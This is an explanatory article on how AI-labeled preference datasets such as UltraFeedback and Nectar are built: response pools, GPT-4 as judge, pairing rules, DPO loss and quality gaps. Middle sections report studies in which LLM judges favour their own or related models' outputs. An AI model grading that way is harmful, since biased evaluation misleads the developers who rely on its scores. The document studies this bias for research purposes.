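# Response pools and quality gaps in AI-labeled preference data

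## How AI-labeled preference pairs are made and used

A preference dataset is a collection of prompts, each with two answers, one of which is marked as better. Developers use these datasets late in training a chat model, after it has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and, usually, to imitate good answers through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Preference training then raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one.

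At first, preference labels came mostly from people. Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, and *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) argued that existing datasets were either small or limited to single tasks such as summarization. It used AI feedback instead, in which a strong language model, called the judge, scores the answers. The answers also come from language models, called generators, and the set of generators a dataset draws on is its response pool. The dataset's builders choose the pool before the judge scores anything, and the judge can only pick the best of the answers the pool supplies.

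### From prompts to scored answers

UltraFeedback, first released in 2023, shows the whole process. Cui and colleagues began with 63,967 prompts from six public sources. ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users had shared, supplied 20,000. Evol-Instruct and UltraChat, two sets of machine-written instructions, supplied 10,000 each. Most of the rest came from FLAN, a large bank of standard language tasks. The team also included the training questions from FalseQA, which rest on false premises, and every question in TruthfulQA. TruthfulQA is itself a benchmark, so a model trained on the raw dataset has already seen its test questions. The team removed 48 prompts that overlapped with three chat test sets and advised users to check the other benchmarks themselves.

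The response pool held 17 generators. Three were commercial: GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Google's Bard. Ten were descended from Meta's LLaMA models: UltraLM at 13 and 65 billion parameters, WizardLM and LLaMA2-Chat at 7, 13 and 70 billion each, Vicuna-33B and Alpaca-7B. The other four were MPT-30B-Chat, Falcon-40B-Instruct, StarChat and Pythia-12B. For each prompt, the team drew four of the 17 at random, which produced 255,864 answers in total, or about 15,000 per generator. Each generator also received a randomly drawn instruction on how to behave, such as to admit uncertainty by using phrases like "I guess", which made the answers more varied.

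The team included several sizes of the same model family in the pool to make writing style less predictive of which answer wins. If a pool had only two generators, a capable one that always writes numbered lists and a weak one that never does, every winning answer would contain a list. A model trained on the pairs could then learn to write lists without learning to answer any better. List-writing would be a spurious feature, meaning one that predicts the label without being what the label is meant to reward. The 7-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA2-Chat write in much the same style, but the larger one usually gives the better answer, so that style appears in both good and bad answers. The protection is uneven because only UltraLM, WizardLM and LLaMA2-Chat appear in more than one size, and they account for eight of the 17 generators. The closest the pool has to a smaller version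 of GPT-4 is GPT-3.5 Turbo.

GPT-4 then scored each answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Each aspect had its own written standard for its scores, and GPT-4 had to give a rationale with every score. Cui and colleagues showed it the prompt and all four answers together so that it would apply the same standard to each answer. When GPT-4 had written one of the four answers, it scored that answer too.

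GPT-4 did not always grade its own answers highest. One prompt in the dataset asks for the consensus on when to take vitamin D supplements. On instruction-following, GPT-4 gave Falcon-40B-Instruct's two-sentence reply a 3, its own answer a 4, and the answers from LLaMA2-70B-Chat and the much smaller UltraLM-13B a 5 each. It remarked that its own answer could have gone into more detail. The ratings rise with answer length here, but one example can't show whether this is a general pattern.

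Cui and colleagues checked GPT-4's judgments against those of three students, who compared 400 pairs of answers, a quarter of them from UltraFeedback and the rest from chat test sets. GPT-4 agreed with the individual students 59.7% of the time, where guessing among win, tie and loss would give 33%. The students often differed too, agreeing with one another between 54.7% and 58.1% of the time, so by this measure GPT-4 was about as good a judge as another student.

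### From scores to pairs

The usual rule for turning four scored answers into a preference pair comes from Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), who trained a small chat model on UltraFeedback in *Zephyr*. They averaged each answer's four aspect scores, marked the answer with the highest mean as chosen, and drew the rejected answer at random from the other three. They preferred a random answer to the lowest-scoring one because it made the pairs more varied and the training task harder.

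This step discards much of the judge's work. Four answers allow six pairs, and Cui and colleagues drew 340,025 comparisons from UltraFeedback for their own model, more than five per prompt. The dataset produced by Tunstall's rule, known as the binarized version, keeps only one pair per prompt. It also merges the four aspects into a mean, so an answer with a 5 for helpfulness and a 3 for truthfulness gets the same score as one with the two reversed, if the other aspects are equal. *Helpful or Safe?* (2026) describes this version as widely used and objects to the merging because a single verdict has to settle any conflict between values such as helpfulness and safety.

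The vitamin D prompt shows how small the gap between the two answers in a pair can be. If its instruction-following ratings of 3, 4, 5 and 5 were the full means, one answer rated 5 would be the chosen answer, and the other would be the rejected answer one time in three.

### From pairs to a trained model

The model that learns from the pairs is the student. Tunstall and colleagues started with Mistral 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They first used SFT on about 200,000 dialogues written by GPT-3.5 Turbo, then trained the model on the UltraFeedback pairs. It scored 7.34 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a chat test that GPT-4 grades, while LLaMA2-Chat-70B, a model ten times the size that had learned from human preferences, scored 6.86. When they skipped SFT, the student learned nothing useful from the pairs. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) calls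 this kind of training distillation, in which a weaker model learns from the output of stronger ones, and distinguishes it from learning directly from human feedback.

The training method rests on a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, which turns hidden quality scores into odds of winning. Suppose each answer y to a prompt x has a reward r(x, y), a single number for how good it is. The probability that answer y₁ beats answer y₂ is then

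P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the difference counts. Rewards of 2 and 1 give the better answer a 73% chance of winning, and so do rewards of 102 and 101. A difference of 2 gives 88%.

The formula cannot represent every pattern of preference. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the formula forces A to beat C 88% of the time, so no set of rewards can describe a judge whose real figure is 75%. A judge who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A fits even less well. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* that a larger model does not remove this kind of error, because the restriction comes from using one number per answer.

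The older method of using the formula has two stages. Developers first train a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a number, to score chosen answers higher than rejected ones. They then use reinforcement learning to train the student to produce answers with high reward, subtracting a penalty that grows as the student differs more from the reference model, a frozen copy of the student from before this training.

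Direct preference optimization (DPO) does the job in one stage. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from a known result: for any reward, the best student under that penalty gives each answer its old probability multiplied by exp(r/β), up to a factor that depends only on the prompt. Here β sets the strength of the penalty. Solving for r expresses the reward through the student's own probabilities, and the unknown factor cancels once one answer's reward is subtracted from the other's. No separate reward model is needed. For one pair, the loss that training tries to lower is

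loss = −log σ(m), with m = β [ log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) ].

In this formula, x is the prompt, y⁺ the chosen answer and y⁻ the rejected one. The student's probability of writing the whole answer y in reply to x is π(y|x), and the reference model's is π₀(y|x). The logarithms are natural. The implicit reward margin, m, is how much more training has raised the student's log-probability for the chosen answer than for the rejected one, multiplied by β. Tunstall and colleagues set β to 0.1.

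In one example pair, the reference model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −140 and the rejected answer −100. Whole answers have very small probabilities because the probabilities of their words are multiplied together. The table shows the loss at the start of training and in two possible later states.

| State of the student | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Margin m | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
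| Start, same as the reference model | −140 | −100 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Chosen up 5, rejected down 15 | −135 | −115 | 0.1 × (5 + 15) = 2 | 0.127 |
| Chosen down 10, rejected down 30 | −150 | −130 | 0.1 × (−10 + 30) = 2 | 0.127 |

The two later states have the same loss, although in the last one the student is less likely to write the chosen answer than it was at the start. In both states, the student is still more likely to write the rejected answer than the chosen one. Wills and colleagues cite both possibilities as reasons not to treat success on the pairs as proof of better writing.

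The DPO loss doesn't use the judge's scores. A pair with mean scores of 5 and 1 enters it in the same way as a pair with mean scores of 4.75 and 4.5, as a prompt, a winner and a loser. DPO's updates give more weight to pairs that the student currently ranks worse, regardless of the score gap, so a wide gap can affect the student only through the text of the two answers. Other losses do use the gap. Cui and colleagues trained a reward model on UltraFeedback with a loss that subtracts the score gap, rescaled to at most 1, from the difference in rewards before applying σ. When the reward difference is 1, the loss is 0.693 for a pair with a rescaled gap of 1 and 0.341 for a pair with a rescaled gap of 0.1, so training pushes harder to separate answers that the judge scored far apart.

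Answers sampled from the student are on-policy, and answers from other models are off-policy. Rafailov and colleagues designed DPO for on-policy answers, with the reference model writing both answers in a pair and people then labeling them. They also expected developers to reuse public datasets, and advised them to run SFT on the chosen answers first to bring the reference model closer to the data. Tunstall and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on pairs from UltraFeedback, whose pool did not include that model, so every pair was off-policy.

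### Newer judges and the usual tests

By 2025 and 2026, newer judges had largely replaced GPT-4, many of them open-weight models that anyone can download, but the pipeline's overall structure stayed the same. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), for example, reused the UltraFeedback prompts and generated answers with 30 open-weight models of 0.5 to 671 billion parameters. Its judge, Qwen 3 235B, scored the same four aspects from 1 to 5 but read each answer separately.

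Melikidze and colleagues tested the resulting students and reward models on five benchmarks common in work on preference data. In AlpacaEval 2, a model answers 805 instructions, and its score is how often GPT-4 Turbo, as judge, prefers its answers to GPT-4 Turbo's own. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, added a correction for length after finding that asking one model for more detail raised its win rate from 50% to 64.3%. With the correction, the win rate rose only to 51.6%. GSM8K consists of grade-school math word problems. IFEval, from Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, has about 500 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum word count. TruthfulQA asks questions that invite common misconceptions. Because UltraFeedback contains those questions, Melikidze and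 colleagues used a decontaminated copy of the dataset. RewardBench 2, from Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, tests reward models instead of students. On most of its 1,865 prompts, the reward model must give its highest score to the one correct answer among four, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

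## Which models' answers are chosen when GPT-4 is in the pool

GPT-4 rated its own UltraFeedback answers higher on average than any other generator's, but only 0.015 points higher than GPT-3.5 Turbo's. WizardLM-70B's average was a third of a point below theirs. The table below shows each generator's mean on the 1-to-5 ratings that Cui and colleagues collected. The last column shows what share of the chosen answers each generator would write if the one with the higher mean always won.

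| Generator | Mean GPT-4 score | Share of chosen answers if the higher mean always won |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4.50 | 23.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.48 | 19.1% |
| WizardLM-70B | 4.15 | 15.3% |
| Bard | 4.12 | 12.0% |
| Vicuna-33B | 3.95 | 9.2% |
| LLaMA2-70B-Chat | 3.92 | 6.9% |
| MPT-30B-Chat | 3.92 | 5.0% |
| WizardLM-13B | 3.91 | 3.5% |
| LLaMA2-13B-Chat | 3.80 | 2.4% |
| UltraLM-65B | 3.70 | 1.5% |
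| UltraLM-13B | 3.64 | 0.8% |
| WizardLM-7B | 3.45 | 0.4% |
| LLaMA2-7B-Chat | 3.41 | 0.2% |
| StarChat | 3.15 | under 0.1% |
| Alpaca-7B | 2.98 | 0% |
| Falcon-40B-Instruct | 2.60 | 0% |
| Pythia-12B | 2.60 | 0% |

### How often GPT-4 can win

UltraFeedback draws four of its 17 generators for each prompt, so GPT-4 answered 23.5% of the prompts, or about 15,000, and wrote at most that share of the chosen answers. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo together could write at most 42.6%, since neither was drawn for the other 57.4% of prompts.

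The last column of the table extends this arithmetic to the whole pool. If the highest mean always wins, the generator ranked k wins when it is drawn with three of the 17 − k generators ranked below it. Its share is C(17 − k, 3) / C(17, 4), where C(n, r) is the number of ways to pick r items from n. If the judge picked winners at random, every generator would get 1/17, or 5.9%. GPT-4's real share should lie between 5.9% and 23.5%, but the means alone aren't enough to narrow that range.

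On individual prompts, a model with a lower mean score often beats one with a higher mean. Bard has a higher mean than Vicuna-33B, but when a user asked for answers in the voice of Shrek, the film ogre, Bard's whole reply was "Ogre." and GPT-4 gave it a 1. Vicuna-33B agreed to play the part and got a 5. A mean of 4.5 on a scale that stops at 5 can also produce many ties at the top, and the winner then depends on how the dataset's builders break them.

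Each model's share of the chosen answers also depends on the version of the dataset, because UltraFeedback has two sets of scores, and using one instead of the other can change which answer is chosen. In addition to the aspect ratings, GPT-4 gave each answer an overall score with a written critique, reading the answers one at a time. Argilla, a company that makes data-labeling tools, built its binarized version from the average of the aspect ratings and left open whether the critique scores would work better.

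GPT-4 can therefore be called the usual winner only for the prompts it answered. If it won 70% of those, for example, it would still have written only 16.5% of the chosen answers in UltraFeedback.

In *CodeUltraFeedback*, Weyssow, Kamanda and colleagues (2024) counted which models wrote the best answers in a dataset with the same design. They took 10,000 programming prompts, drew four of 14 models to answer each, and had GPT-3.5 Turbo score the answers on one quality per prompt, such as readability. GPT-4 Turbo had the highest mean score, 3.98, followed by GPT-3.5 Turbo at 3.69 and WizardCoder-33B at 3.39. But a model other than GPT-4 Turbo wrote the best answer on 73% of the prompts.

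The two leading models together wrote 27% of the chosen answers, but the draw included at least one of them on only 50.5% of the prompts. They wrote the chosen answer on about 53% of those prompts, compared with 28% if the choice were random and 100% if the model with the highest mean score always won. Each of the lower-scoring models wrote at least 3.1% of the chosen answers, compared with 7.1% if the choice were random.

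In Melikidze and colleagues' pool of 30 open-weight models, UltraFeedback's rule similarly selected the stronger models only slightly more often than the weaker ones. The smaller models often failed but sometimes wrote a high-scoring answer, and in a random draw such an answer needs to beat only three others to be chosen.

### When GPT-4 answers every prompt

If every list of candidates includes GPT-4, the ceiling on its share of chosen answers rises from 23.5% to 100%. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) describes a small case of this kind, with GPT-4 standing in for a human who picks the best answer. In one training set, each query has one answer from GPT-3.5 and one from GPT-4. In the other, each query has one from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4. GPT-4's answers were chosen about 70% of the time in both sets.

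GPT-4's 70% share means different things in the two sets. In the set with one answer from each model, a random choice would favor GPT-4 half the time, so 70% is a clear lead. In the set where GPT-4 wrote three of the four answers, a random choice would favor it 75% of the time, so 70% is slightly below chance. Each GPT-4 answer in that set was chosen about 23% of the time on average, compared with about 30% for the single GPT-3.5 answer. Counting only which model wrote the chosen answer would make GPT-4 look dominant in both sets.

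The result also depends on what the judge is asked. *RLHF and IIA* used one prompt that asked for a concise answer and another that asked for an informative one. The judge typically chose GPT-3.5, whose answers were shorter, under the first prompt and GPT-4 under the second. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) ranked many more models on each kind of preference and found the same reversal. GPT-4 ranked first overall but third on conciseness, where GPT-3.5 ranked first. Google's PaLM 2 fell from sixth overall to fourteenth on conciseness. UltraFeedback's four aspects include helpfulness but not brevity, so its judge has little reason to reward short answers.

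Nectar is the best-known large corpus that ranks GPT-4's answers alongside those of weaker models. Researchers at UC Berkeley built it to train a chat model called Starling-7B. According to The Decoder's *Starling-7B is a compact but capable LLM trained with AI feedback*, it has 183,000 prompts with seven answers each, which makes 21 pairs per prompt and 3.8 million comparisons in total. The models that generated the answers include GPT-4, two versions of GPT-3.5, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama2-7B. GPT-4 ranked the seven answers to each prompt, and the researchers devised a procedure to counter its bias toward the answers it read first.

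Unlike UltraFeedback's pool, Nectar's was not a random draw from a fixed list. *RED* (2024), which trains on Nectar, notes that some of the seven answers came from existing datasets instead of fresh generation. GPT-4 can rank first only on prompts that have a GPT-4 answer among the seven, which could be all of them. A random ranking would put each answer first 14.3% of the time. GPT-4 likely takes a high share of first places, since its named rivals are older OpenAI models and models with 7 billion parameters, but The Decoder doesn't report how many it takes.

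### Better answers or a favorable judge

GPT-4 could win because it writes better answers or because, as the judge, it favors its own writing. Human votes help distinguish these explanations. In Chatbot Arena, a website run by the research group LMSYS, users compare two answers without knowing which models wrote them. The site turns the votes into ratings on the Elo system from chess, in which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one in favor of the higher-rated model.

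LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) rated five models that match UltraFeedback generators, at least by name. GPT-4 had 1153 points, GPT-3.5 Turbo 1112, WizardLM-70B 1096, Vicuna-33B 1093 and Llama-2-70B-chat 1069. The scores GPT-4 gave put the five in the same order, so favoritism isn't needed to explain why GPT-4 comes first.

Human ratings and GPT-4's scores differ on how far apart the models are. The largest gap in the human ratings is between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, at 41 points, which means GPT-4 would win 56% of their matches. GPT-4 as judge gave those two almost the same score. Its largest gap, a third of a point on its own scale, was between GPT-3.5 Turbo and WizardLM-70B, where people rated GPT-3.5 Turbo only 16 points higher.

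This pattern is evidence against the idea that GPT-4 recognizes its own answers and rates them higher, because it gave GPT-3.5 Turbo nearly the same mean score. The pattern is consistent with GPT-4 favoring the style of OpenAI's models in general, but it could also arise without bias. UltraFeedback contains many standard language tasks that Arena users rarely ask about, and the 1-to-5 scale leaves little room at the top for differences between the best models. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

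Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) ran the main experiment on self-preference in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-7b-chat summarize 1,000 news articles from each of two collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, which also supplied human-written summaries. Each model then compared its own summary with another and picked the better one, without being told who wrote either. Because models often favor an answer because of its position, the researchers showed every pair in both orders and averaged the model's confidence across the two. Llama 2 reversed its choice in 89% of pairs when the order changed, GPT-3.5 in 58% and GPT-4 in 25%.

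All three models tended to prefer their own summaries. Some of this preference might be deserved, since the team did not measure the quality of each summary, but quality judged by a shared standard cannot explain all of it. If two judges respond only to quality and agree on what it is, their confidence in their own summaries should add up to 1. For example, if one is 60% sure that its own are better, the other should be 40% sure that its own are. For each pair of models, the sum was more than 1, so both models preferred their own work on at least some articles. Two judges with different tastes, each writing to its own taste, would also produce a sum above 1.

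Panickssery and colleagues then asked whether models prefer their own text because they recognize it. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 passed 90% after fine-tuning on 500 examples. Across models, self-preference rose roughly linearly with self-recognition. The team also labeled each summary with its source, sometimes falsely. On XSUM, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to favoring whichever summary carried their own name. On CNN/DailyMail, the labels made no clear difference, and Llama 2 showed no difference on either dataset. The team describes its evidence for a causal link as initial.

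*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) tested the effect of names more directly. It gave models such as ChatGPT-4o cues about identity and compared how they evaluated candidates and technologies linked to themselves or to a rival. The preference for the self-linked option held up under several kinds of statistical analysis. This bias could affect a preference dataset only if the judge was told or guessed each answer's source.

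These experiments don't establish how large the effect is in UltraFeedback. The XSUM summaries were single sentences of at most 30 words, while UltraFeedback answers average about 300 tokens (words or pieces of words), and longer texts may be easier to recognize. Panickssery and colleagues also note that a 2023 study by Koo and colleagues found the opposite ranking, with GPT-4 showing less self-preference than GPT-3.5 in question answering. In CodeUltraFeedback, the judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, scored GPT-4 Turbo's answers above its own in 51.6% of comparisons.

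### Judges related to the generator

A judge can also favor a model that resembles it or learned from it. In one form of this, called preference leakage, a judge favors models trained on text generated by the judge or a closely related model. Malik and colleagues found a mild form of this favoritism in reward models, which developers make by further training an existing language model. Each reward model tended to rank answers from its own base model slightly higher than other reward models did, whichever preference data it was trained on. For this reason, the team drew the answers for its benchmark from many models.

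CodeUltraFeedback contains a useful test case, although Weyssow and colleagues didn't design it as one. They trained CodeLlama-7B-Instruct in two ways, with SFT on answers GPT-4 wrote and with DPO on pairs GPT-3.5 Turbo labeled. Two judges then graded the results from 1 to 10, both using GPT-4 Turbo's answers as a reference.

| Version of CodeLlama-7B-Instruct | GPT-3.5 Turbo as judge | GPT-4 Turbo as judge |
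|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.46 | 4.72 |
| SFT on GPT-4's answers | 5.83 | 5.84 |
| DPO on GPT-3.5 Turbo's labels | 6.79 | 5.08 |
| SFT, then DPO | 7.08 | 5.85 |

SFT on GPT-4's answers raised the score by 1.12 points when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge and by 0.37 when GPT-3.5 Turbo was. DPO on GPT-3.5 Turbo's labels raised it by 0.36 with GPT-4 Turbo as judge and by 1.33 with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each judge scored the larger gain for the model trained on data from that judge or a close relative. Weyssow and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 Turbo may prefer certain styles of answer. The two judges could also weight different qualities. In a small check against two human graders, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with the humans more than GPT-4 did, which gives no reason to trust GPT-4 over GPT-3.5.

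Models trained with GPT-4's labels have also done better in GPT-4's grading than in human votes. Tunstall and colleagues' Zephyr model beat Llama-2-70B-chat on MT-Bench, which GPT-4 grades, but Arena users preferred Llama-2-70B-chat. LMSYS rated it at 1069 and Zephyr at 1045, from more than 8,000 votes each. Training on Nectar raised Starling-7B's MT-Bench score from 7.81 to 8.09, but its Arena rating was 1083, against 1077 for OpenChat 3.5, the model it started from. With 2,250 votes for Starling, that six-point difference can't be distinguished from noise. MT-Bench and the Arena use different questions, so the contrast doesn't prove that GPT-4 favored models trained on its labels, but it does mean that a gain measured only by GPT-4 is weak evidence of better answers.

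The evidence suggests that GPT-4 leads the weak half of the UltraFeedback pool mainly because its answers are better. People also preferred GPT-4 to the strong open models, but by margins small enough that a modest bias in the judge could change many individual winners. Finding out how many would require unrelated judges, or people, to rescore the same answers.

### Whose style the student learns

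The student learns to write more like the answers in the chosen column, whatever the reason they were chosen. If GPT-4 answers every prompt and wins 70% of the time, 70% of that column has GPT-4's usual length, layout and tone, whereas the column is a mixture when GPT-4 appears in a quarter of the lists. Weyssow and colleagues count the spread of winners in their dataset as an advantage because it lowers the risk that the student will mimic a single model.

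How closely the student model copies the winning answer depends on the training method. *RED* used only Nectar's first-ranked answers for SFT, leaving out those over 1,024 characters. This is plain distillation, because the student imitates the winning text directly. *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence* (2025) used the first-ranked answer as the chosen one in preference training and dropped the second-ranked answer to reduce noise in the pairs. Distillation is only partial in this case, because the DPO loss compares two answers, and its effects on a habit they share, such as opening with a summary, roughly cancel. The student therefore learns GPT-4's habits mainly from pairs where the losing answer lacks them, and learns little about GPT-4's general style from pairs in which GPT-4 wrote both answers.

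Consistent with this account, Starling's developers reported that their training mainly improved the style of the answers, especially their helpfulness, and left knowledge, mathematics and coding about the same or slightly worse. The model's license, described in Hugging Face's *Starling LM 7B alpha* (2023), reflects the source of the data by limiting the model to non-commercial use and making it subject to OpenAI's terms for generated data.

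GPT-4 did not answer 76.5% of the prompts in UltraFeedback, and it influences the student on those prompts only by choosing among other models' answers. Removing GPT-4 from the pool would remove its answers from the chosen column, but its judgments would still determine which of the remaining answers the student learns to prefer.

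## How the pool and the pairing rule set the quality gap

The quality gap of a pair is the judge's score for the chosen answer minus its score for the rejected answer, so a pair with scores of 4.75 and 3.5 has a gap of 1.25. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) calls the same difference, measured with a reward model, the reward margin. The average gap in a dataset depends on how much the pool's candidates for each prompt differ in quality and on the pairing rule, which picks the chosen and rejected answers from the scored candidates.

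### The gap when scores follow a bell curve

Suppose the candidates' scores on a prompt are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. The mean does not affect the gap between two scores, because it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

On average, the best of n candidates scores e(n) × s above the mean, where

e(n) = n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(n−1) dx.

φ(x) is the height of the standard bell curve at x, and Φ(x) is the probability that a draw falls below x. The formula weights each possible winning score x by the chance that one of the n candidates scores x and the other n − 1 score below it. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (Cook, 2022) gives the general version for any rank. A table from the University of Washington lists e(4) as 1.03 and e(30) as 2.04.

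The gap for each pairing rule follows from e(n). The best of four candidates scores 1.03s above the mean on average and, because the bell curve is symmetric, the worst scores 1.03s below it. Pairing the best with the worst therefore gives an average gap of 2.06s. Pairing the best with a random other candidate gives a smaller gap. The four candidates' expected deviations from the mean add up to zero, so the other three must total 1.03s below the mean, an average of 0.34s each. The gap is therefore 1.03s + 0.34s = 1.37s. With n candidates, the gap under this second rule is e(n) × n/(n − 1) × s.

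| Candidates | Best against second best | Best against a random other | Best against worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13s | 1.13s | 1.13s |
| 4 | 0.73s | 1.37s | 2.06s |
| 8 | 0.57s | 1.63s | 2.85s |
| 16 | 0.48s | 1.88s | 3.53s |
| 30 | 0.43s | 2.11s | 4.09s |

The pairing rule matters more as the number of candidates grows. Going from four candidates to 30 nearly doubles the quality gap between the best and worst answers. It widens the gap between the best answer and a random other answer by only about half, and it narrows the gap between the two best answers.

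The gaps in individual pairs vary widely around these averages. Under Tunstall and colleagues' best-against-random rule, a third of the pairs match the best answer with the second-best, with an average gap of 0.73s. Another third match it with the third-best, with an average gap of 1.33s, and the rest match it with the worst, with an average gap of 2.06s.

A dataset's builders can also set the gap directly. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) drew 200 answers per prompt from a single model and approximated the answers' rewards with a normal curve, though they note that real rewards are often skewed or clustered. They then picked answers at fixed points on the curve, such as two standard deviations above and below the mean. Those two answers are about four standard deviations apart however many answers the model writes, whereas the best and worst of 200 are about 5.5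 standard deviations apart. When there are too few answers to estimate the curve, they use the lowest of five in place of the answer two standard deviations below the mean. On a normal curve, the lowest of five averages only 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, so this substitution narrows the gap.

### Mixed, strong and weak pools

The spread s comes from differences between generators and from variation among each generator's own answers. Its square, s², is the variance between generators plus the variance within them. Xiao and colleagues' pairs had only variation within a generator, since one model wrote every answer.

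In UltraFeedback, the 17 generators' mean scores have a standard deviation of 0.55 points. If every generator always scored its mean, the normal formula would give an average gap of 0.76 points between the best answer and one of the other three chosen at random. Averaging over all 2,380 possible sets of four generators gives 0.73, so the normal approximation is good here. Each generator's scores also vary from answer to answer, which makes the actual average gap wider.

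The table below applies the same simplification to five draws of four generators.

| Generators drawn | Highest mean | Best against a random other | Best against worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Alpaca-7B, Falcon-40B-Instruct, Pythia-12B | 4.50 | 1.77 | 1.90 |
| GPT-4, Vicuna-33B, UltraLM-13B, Pythia-12B | 4.50 | 1.10 | 1.90 |
| GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, WizardLM-70B, Bard | 4.50 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| WizardLM-7B, LLaMA2-7B-Chat, Falcon-40B-Instruct, Pythia-12B | 3.45 | 0.58 | 0.85 |
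| WizardLM-7B, LLaMA2-7B-Chat, StarChat, Alpaca-7B | 3.45 | 0.27 | 0.47 |

A pool that mixes strong and weak generators produces many wide gaps. In the table's first draw, every possible rejected answer comes from a model at least 1.5 points below GPT-4, so the pair is easy whichever rule the builders use, meaning the student learns to tell the two answers apart almost at once. In the second draw, the gap depends on the rule. Best against worst always rejects Pythia-12B's answer, while a random choice rejects it a third of the time and is just as likely to reject the answer from Vicuna-33B, which is only 0.55 points below GPT-4.

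Draws like these are common in UltraFeedback, where about 45% of draws include at least one of the four highest-scoring generators and at least one of the four lowest. If every answer received its generator's mean score, about 29% of pairs would have a gap of a point or more under the random rule, compared with about two-thirds under the best-against-worst rule. About a fifth of the random rule's pairs would have a gap of less than a quarter of a point. A single answer can score far from its generator's mean, as Bard's did on the Shrek prompt.

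A uniformly strong pool produces narrow gaps between good answers, as in the third draw. Even the worst of those four generators averages 4.12.

A uniformly weak pool produces low-quality responses, but the gaps between them can be narrow or wide. In both weak draws in the table, the best generator has a lower mean than every generator in the strong draw. Yet UltraFeedback's six lowest-scoring generators differ more from one another than its five highest do, with standard deviations of 0.34 and 0.22. Weak models can also be erratic, and two models that each fail half the time will often produce one good answer and one bad one, even if their means are identical. On a problem too hard for any of them, all the candidates may be wrong and the gap close to zero, so a narrow gap doesn't show that both answers are good.

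Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, built pools of all three kinds from UltraFeedback. They sorted the 17 generators into top, middle and bottom groups by mean score and made 10,000 pairs from each group, alongside the full mixed dataset. They took the best answer as chosen and a random lower-scoring one as rejected, which rules out pairs with a gap of zero. Restricting the generators also leaves fewer candidates, because UltraFeedback has only four answers per prompt. With a group of six generators, 78% of the prompts that have at least two usable answers have exactly two. For those prompts, all three pairing rules give the same pair, and the expected gap falls from 1.37s with four answers to 1.13s, in addition to any change in s.

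*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) describes a way to avoid this complication by changing the pool while keeping four candidates and the best-against-random pairing rule. It resamples the answers so that more of them come from a chosen band of rewards, such as around the 15th or 85th percentile.

### Ceilings and ties

The bell-curve formula can predict scores above the top of the judge's scale. When Melikidze and colleagues applied UltraFeedback's pairing rule to their pool of 30 newer models, the chosen answers averaged 4.747 and the rejected ones 3.810, a gap of 0.94. The rule picks the rejected answer at random from the other three, so the average candidate scored about 4.04, and the formula for four candidates implies that s is about 0.68. With the same s, the best of 30 candidates should average about 5.4, which is impossible on a scale that stops at 5. Choosing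 from 30 answers instead of four could therefore raise the average chosen score by at most a quarter of a point, however much better the answers really were.

The ceiling matters most for strong pools. Suppose a judge gives each of four answers a single rating, and each answer independently has a 50% chance of a 5. Two or more answers will get a 5 on 69% of prompts, and the random rule will pair a 5 with another 5 on 35%. If each answer has only a 20% chance of a 5, those figures fall to 18% and 7%.

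Real judges produce many ties. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) tested three, from the Nemotron, DeepSeek and Qwen families. On a 5-point scale, two random candidates got the same score 24–30% of the time. The top score was tied on 60–66% of prompts, so chance decided the winner there. On a 100-point scale, the judges gave a few scores so often that they used the equivalent of only about seven to ten equally common levels, which implies that 10–14% of random pairs would still tie.

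UltraFeedback reduces ties by averaging four aspect ratings, which allows 17 different scores from 1 to 5. But no answer can score higher than one with four 5s, even if it is better.

Judges that read one answer at a time tend to give high scores. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had several models rate the answers in existing preference pairs separately. On a 10-point scale, chosen answers often scored above 8, but Qwen2.5 70B and a judge called Selene-1 gave the rejected answers averages between 7 and 8. On a 5-point scale, Llama 70B rated the chosen answer higher in only 50.1% of pairs, and InternLM2.5 20B did so in 16.9%. In the remaining pairs, the two answers tied or the rejected one scored higher.

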